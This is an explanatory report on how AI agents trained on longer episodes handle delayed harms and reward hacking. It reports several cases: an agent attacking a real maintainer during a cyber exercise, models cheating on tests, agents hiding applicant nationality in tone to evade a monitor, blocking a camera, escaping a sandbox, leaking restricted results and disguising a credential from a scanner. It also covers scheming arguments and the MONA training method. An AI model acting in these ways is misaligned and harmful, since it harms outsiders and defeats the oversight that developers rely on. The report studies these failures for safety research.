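A model could avoid unpenalised harms if it recognised them and acted on that recognition. Tests that followed an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that this can fail. In July 2026, while attempting a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs.

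During the incident, Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. The researchers summarised the model's run up to the point of the attack, as agents do on long tasks, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator supplied the results of its actions. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked what it thought of the attack.

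After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

An explicit prohibition therefore affected Mythos 5 far more than evidence of harm did. That looks more like following a rule about forbidden actions than caring about consequences. Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The share of attacking runs that included any reasoning about real harm ranged from 11% to 57% across models.

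Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. They had no details of that training, so they couldn't test the idea. If they are right, longer episodes could help even if they end before delayed harms appear, because they would let an agent practise caution on the kind of work where it now fails. But the agent would practise that caution only if the grader penalised harm to outsiders during those episodes.

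UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. When a user challenged the behaviour, fewer than half of the models' replies called it wrong, according to CyberScoop.

### Why newer models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They read the models' reasoning to see why they stopped when they did:

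| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
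| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was out of bounds or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. A grader that counted only attacks would treat them alike, even though GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Written reasoning can leave out a model's actual motives, so this comparison is only suggestive.

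The fall from Mythos 5 to the newer Claude models is the most encouraging result here. It fits Anthropic's finding, from its own cybersecurity incidents, that biased reasoning declined across successive models. Anthropic tentatively attributes that decline to changes in its training environments. But the newer models also suspected an alignment test more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests.

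In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's output correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate how often it would attack real people.

Caution that depends on the agent recognising a test would be almost useless against delayed harms. An agent deleting files on an ordinary company server sees no sign of a test, and the loss appears weeks after anyone has stopped watching.

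### Careful in one setting, careless in another

Opus 5.5's caution about cheating and hacking didn't extend to its treatment of suppliers and customers. It never cheated in Vaid's experiments and never delivered an attack in AISI's simulated exercises, but it lied to suppliers and refused refunds when it ran the simulated vending business. It may have been less careful with the business because it was a simulation, or its training may have covered cheating and hacking more thoroughly than the treatment of customers.

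Training coding agents to avoid one side effect may also fail to stop them from causing others. OpenAI rewarded earlier models for preserving users' edits, yet the later GPT-5.6 Sol deleted some users' files. If Sol had the same training, learning to preserve edits didn't reliably prevent other deletions. Voss reports more encouraging transfer from training on sequences of tasks, although those agents may only have learned to work around earlier damage, not to avoid causing it.

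Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries like the one in the shared-cache example. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA reports rates for other models, from 4.1% for both Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 to 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

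Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so the best models can't have trained on those exact scenarios. Their low rates suggest that what they learned carries over at least to new examples of similar problems. Capability alone probably doesn't explain the differences between models. CyberScoop reports that AISI found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and that AISI's researchers attribute cheating to training and alignment methods.

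These rates can't show whether longer episodes teach caution, because the models differ in data, graders and alignment training as well as episode length. To isolate the effect of length, a developer would have to train copies of one model on the same tasks with the same grader, changing only how long each episode runs.

### Measuring transfer by holding harms back

A developer could measure *g* by leaving some known harms out of the grader. One copy of a model would train with penalties for ten kinds of damage, and another would train on the same tasks without those penalties. The developer would then test both copies on those ten kinds and on ten others that neither copy was penalised for.

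Suppose the copy trained without penalties causes each kind of damage in 20% of test runs. The other copy causes the penalised kinds in 2% and the unpenalised kinds in 14%. Those are reductions of 90% and 30%, so

*g* = 30% ÷ 90% ≈ 0.33

With coverage of 22%, about 57% of the total harm would remain, compared with 80% if nothing had transferred.

Some of the harms left unpenalised should come up during training, in situations where causing them saves the agent time, because reward may then erode its general caution. Others should first appear in the test. The unpenalised set should include both slow harms, such as lost backups, and quick ones, such as a broken build, because an agent could learn to avoid harms that surface the same day and still ignore those that surface a month later. The developer can score the slow harms by inspecting the server at the end of the run, since they already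 know what to look for.

An easier test could use a phone agent like the one Beechey and colleagues trained, which practised cleaning up after itself in four of its eight training tasks. Counting how often the agent restores the phone after the other four, where cleaning up earns no reward, would give a rough first estimate of whether the habit spreads.

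## What new risks do longer episodes create?

If an agent's score depends on later consequences, the agent has a reason to avoid delayed harms, but also a reason to hide them. Suppose an agent could delete a server's backups in week one, the disk fails in week three, and the grader then reads the server's error log. The agent could protect its score by keeping the backups or by switching off the logging. In a two-hour episode, switching off the logging wouldn't have helped its score, because the disk wouldn't have failed before scoring.

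### Planning a month ahead

Carlsmith considers month-long episodes as part of a longer study of "schemers", meaning models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. The argument has three steps:

1. Training on month-long episodes rewards a model for planning a month ahead.
2. A model that seeks reward within such an episode starts to look like a schemer. For example, it could gain by helping to take over the reward process, if that paid off within the month.
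3. Training still gives the model no direct push to care about anything after the month ends.

The first step assumes that training can connect a score with actions taken weeks earlier. That connection may be weak because so much noise builds up over a long run. Experiments by Mehta and colleagues also suggest that a model can learn to handle long projects from short tasks. Long episodes may therefore matter less for teaching a model to plan than for giving it a reason to plan around its score.

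The second step seems right about behaviour during the month, but the resemblance lasts only until the month's work is scored. A model whose only goal is this month's reward has no reason to wait a year for a better opportunity. It would take any chance to cheat that increased that reward, so developers could expose it by offering one that it didn't recognise as a test.

The third step follows from the definition of the incentivized episode. Training even penalises a model that gives up reward this month to pursue a later goal. However, it doesn't penalise a model for having a long-term goal that leaves its reward unchanged, and a schemer would earn full reward until it could act on its goal.

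Carlsmith still thinks that longer episodes make long-term goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on them would be more used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them, which could help it pursue a long-term goal if one arose. Carlsmith also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about the next month is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than one trained to care about the next five minutes, but doesn't know how to justify it.

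Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, is less worried about that extension. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah expected developers to train on episodes of a week or a month at most. Shah's default prediction is that a model trained this way would exploit its reward within that period, whereas planning to take over the world would require much longer-term goals. Shah accepts that short-term deception could generalise into such goals, but sees no argument that it probably will.

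Both therefore expect the direct effect of longer episodes to be cheating within the episode. There is more evidence about that than about scheming.

### Cheating on longer tasks

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, the largest of which was building an operating-system kernel. The agents could run one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set combined the features, as real users would. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test might do both in one query.

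Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates tended to be wider on larger tasks. At the 90th percentile of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Giving agents more steps to improve their code did not reliably close the gap. One "compiler" consisted of 2,900 lines that matched the test inputs against a stored table.

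Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. An agent whose features don't work together may have failed at a hard task. Program size also explained only about a fifth of the variation. But whether the agent was hacking the reward matters less for delayed harm, because either way the defect shows only when somebody uses the features together.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests cheating more directly by comparing standard tasks with harder versions in which the honest solution takes more steps, handles more data or has a tighter budget, while the available exploits stay the same. Every model cheated more on the harder versions, including models that had never cheated on the standard ones. An agent has more to gain from a shortcut when the honest work would take a month rather than an hour.

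Long runs also give agents time for elaborate attempts to cheat. In SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of large software projects, Desai and colleagues found at least one attempt to cheat on 15 of the 20 projects, and several attempts took more than 30 steps. The attempts used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same project. None earned any reward, so a careful grader can still avoid rewarding cheating in long runs.

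These tests all used models that had already been trained. They show that long tasks give a model more opportunity and motive to cheat, but not that training on long episodes makes it more inclined to cheat.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to train agents without rewarding multi-step reward hacking, which they define as an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to get high reward. Switching off the error log in week one and losing the backups in week two would be an example.

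Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and correcting the reward, but that fails if nobody understands what the agent is doing. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so a baffling strategy that wins is a good one, but when the reward is flawed, a baffling strategy that scores well may be exploiting the flaw instead.

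The name MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards

while MONA favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. It must not depend on the action's actual results.

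In the server example, switching off the log earns nothing in week one, but ordinary training still reinforces it because of the good score in week three. MONA counts only the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, and the overseer has no reason to approve of switching off a log. MONA therefore doesn't reinforce the trick, even if the overseer never suspects that it is part of a plan.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, using the same rewards for both. The first two environments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps.

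In one experiment, the agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. Ordinary training taught the agent to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Training with MONA led to a lower measured reward but better code.

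In one experiment, an agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten version alone. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, but the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the agent scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of it. The agent was passing it on through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's doubtfully when the facts were identical. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions, and the agent scored about as well as it could without that information.

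In a small gridworld, the agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera detected the box going in. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent could push in both and earn two points. Agents trained to look many steps ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent didn't.

The experiments are good evidence that the incentive exists and that MONA removes it, because the rewards were the same and only the span of optimisation changed. They are weaker evidence about month-long episodes, because the researchers built each environment to contain a hack and even the longest episodes were limited to 50 steps.

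### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA can use only strategies that make sense to its overseer. AlphaGo's move would have been difficult, if not impossible, to learn this way, because people didn't see the point of it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues suggest MONA for much more capable systems, or for safety properties where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They do not recommend it for current systems, because developers can usually still detect when those systems cheat.

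MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes one step. In the coding environment, the agent could still write code that returned the expected answers without solving the problem. Deleting backups is also a single step, so the only protection is an overseer who realises that it's a bad idea.

MONA's safety depends heavily on how the overseer predicts whether an action will be useful. The safest method is for a person to predict whether the action would help them finish the task themselves, but this limits the agent to plans that the person could carry out. Predicting how useful the action would be if the agent continued the task is less restrictive. Overseers could also consult a prediction market or run a simulation. As approval depends more on outcomes, MONA becomes more like ordinary reinforcement learning, and the incentive for multi-step hacks returns.

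This happened in the loan environment. A fixed copy of the agent made the loan decision, and approval was based on the result instead of on a model's judgment of the rewritten application. The agent again hid nationality in its tone, and the copy detected it.

That result complicates the case for simulated outcomes, which Liang and colleagues used to stop a chatbot from misleading shoppers. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such feedback can help with flattery, but warn that it can reward multi-step plans. That risk is greater for a server agent than for the shopping chatbot because the agent controls the files a simulation would start from.

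*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up study, replaced the perfect overseer in the camera gridworld with one that learned from examples. In the original data, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of runs, while MONA with a perfect overseer eliminated hacking and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9% of runs. The best learned overseer also prevented all hacking, but its agent showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

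Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. With more training, it might have learned the task, the hack or both, so the result doesn't show that imperfect overseers are safe but useless.

### Pushing costs past the moment of scoring

An agent can protect its score by preventing a harm or by postponing it until after scoring. Suppose that at hour 40 of a 72-hour episode, a server's disk is about to fail. Copying everything to a new disk takes hours, while a quick repair keeps the old one running until day five, after the episode has ended. Both options avoid the penalty for a disk failure, but the quick repair leaves more time for the rest of the job. By day five, the company may have more data on the disk and lose more when it fails.

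A two-hour episode wouldn't reward either repair, because the failure would come after the episode ended. The longer episode therefore gives the agent an incentive to postpone the failure as well as to prevent it. In the earlier model, if the agent learns to stretch the mean delay from 8 hours to 72, the share of harms that occur before a 72-hour episode ends falls from 89% to 37%.

In Heath's financial example, a trading system earns small, steady profits while building up exposure to a rare but enormous loss. Even a year-long episode would usually reward this strategy. If the loss comes once every ten years on average, about 90% of year-long episodes will end before it happens.

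Developers can reduce what an agent gains by postponing a harm if they keep the scoring time unpredictable. If the time until scoring follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 72 hours, postponing a harm by a day reduces its expected penalty by only about 28%. With a fixed deadline, the same delay could remove the whole penalty. Graders can also look for problems the agent has left behind, such as unpaid bills or disk errors, if the developers know which ones to look for.

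### Not knowing when to stop

Training on long runs could also make an agent keep going when it should stop. Dang, Just and Jia (*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, 2026) trained versions of a small model to imitate about 59,000 recorded runs by a stronger one. Each version was trained on only the first part of each run, up to roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens, and then tested eight times on each task.

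Going from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens raised the number of successful attempts from 78 to 111. At 16,000 tokens there were 110 successful attempts, while the number of tasks solved at least once fell from 29 to 26. Successful runs also got longer, from an average of 10.8 rounds of commands to 12.7.

The longest training raised successes from three in eight to seven in eight on a task in which a build has to fail before the agent can repair it. But on a simple web-scraping task, the model trained on 8,000 tokens succeeded every time, while the one trained on 16,000 succeeded five times. In several of its failures, the second model wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem, and then broke the script or kept making the same correction. Dang and colleagues call this over-persistence. An agent that has already freed enough disk space could do similar damage by looking for more to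 delete.

The evidence for individual tasks is thin. Dang and colleagues treat a difference of one or two successes as noise, and on the web-scraping task the model trained with a 12,000-token cut-off had three successes, the fewest of the three longer cut-offs. Length alone may not be the problem. A model trained first with an 8,000-token cut-off and then on all the suitable longer runs reached 123 successes, although it also went through more rounds of training. Because these models learned by imitation, the results don't show what longer episodes do in reinforcement learning.

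OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes more serious consequences of persistence. Earlier OpenAI models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but a new model, designed to work alone for very long periods, often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published results that it had been told to share only inside the company. In another, it disguised a login credential so that a scanner wouldn't catch it.

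OpenAI paused internal access and built a monitor that examines whole runs, because steps that look acceptable separately can add up to something nobody would approve. OpenAI doesn't say whether long training episodes caused the persistence. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts, and that training them to remember kept the new model aligned for longer. Some risks of long runs may therefore be hard to fix without training on long runs.

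### Is an agent that ignores later outcomes reckless?

In MONA, the overseer's approval is meant to stop an agent trained only on immediate results from acting recklessly. Without it, the agent would delete the backups to free the disk, because it would have no reason to think about next month. Approval would probably prevent a familiar danger like this one.

The objection is much stronger for harms the overseer doesn't foresee. In a long episode, a failure lowers the score even if nobody predicted it, provided the environment contains it and the grader counts it. MONA excludes this feedback by design, because rewarding an agent for results nobody predicted would also reward strategies nobody understands.

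An overseer's foresight doesn't have to be perfect for the agent to be useful. In the coding environment, the judge ignored how well the tests covered the problem, and the agent still learned to write better code. But the experiments used known tasks with known hacks, so they didn't test whether an overseer could foresee an unfamiliar harm.

Approval may not remove the risk of scheming either. Carlsmith discusses a model that is rewarded now for actions that seem likely to make a company successful in three years. An overseer may be unable to tell whether that success would come with serious harm to others, whereas a reward based on the actual results could reflect that harm. The model might then learn a long-term goal that the overseer didn't intend, and the length of the episode wouldn't limit how far ahead that goal extended. Carlsmith concludes that training for long-term goals makes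 scheming more likely, in long or short episodes. MONA weakens one cause of scheming, since the agent gains nothing in training from setting up a later reward.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise version of MONA that counts real rewards within a fixed window of steps after each action and uses approval for everything later. In the camera gridworld, a longer window made hacking more common but also tended to improve performance, especially when the overseer's approval was unreliable. Even with very noisy approval, some window lengths gave good performance without hacking.

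Suppose the window is eight hours and the environment keeps running for eight hours after the agent's last action. Of harms with a mean delay of eight hours, 63% would appear in time to count against the action that caused them. Of harms with a mean delay of 30 days, only 1.1% would, so the overseer would have to foresee the rest. The agent could still gain from any hack that succeeded within eight hours.

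Developers can also use late outcomes to correct the overseer, as they would a grader, instead of using them to reward the agent. No agent is then rewarded for the eventual results of its own plan, so it has no incentive to manipulate them. But developers can make this correction only after the harm occurs, so the company still loses its invoices.
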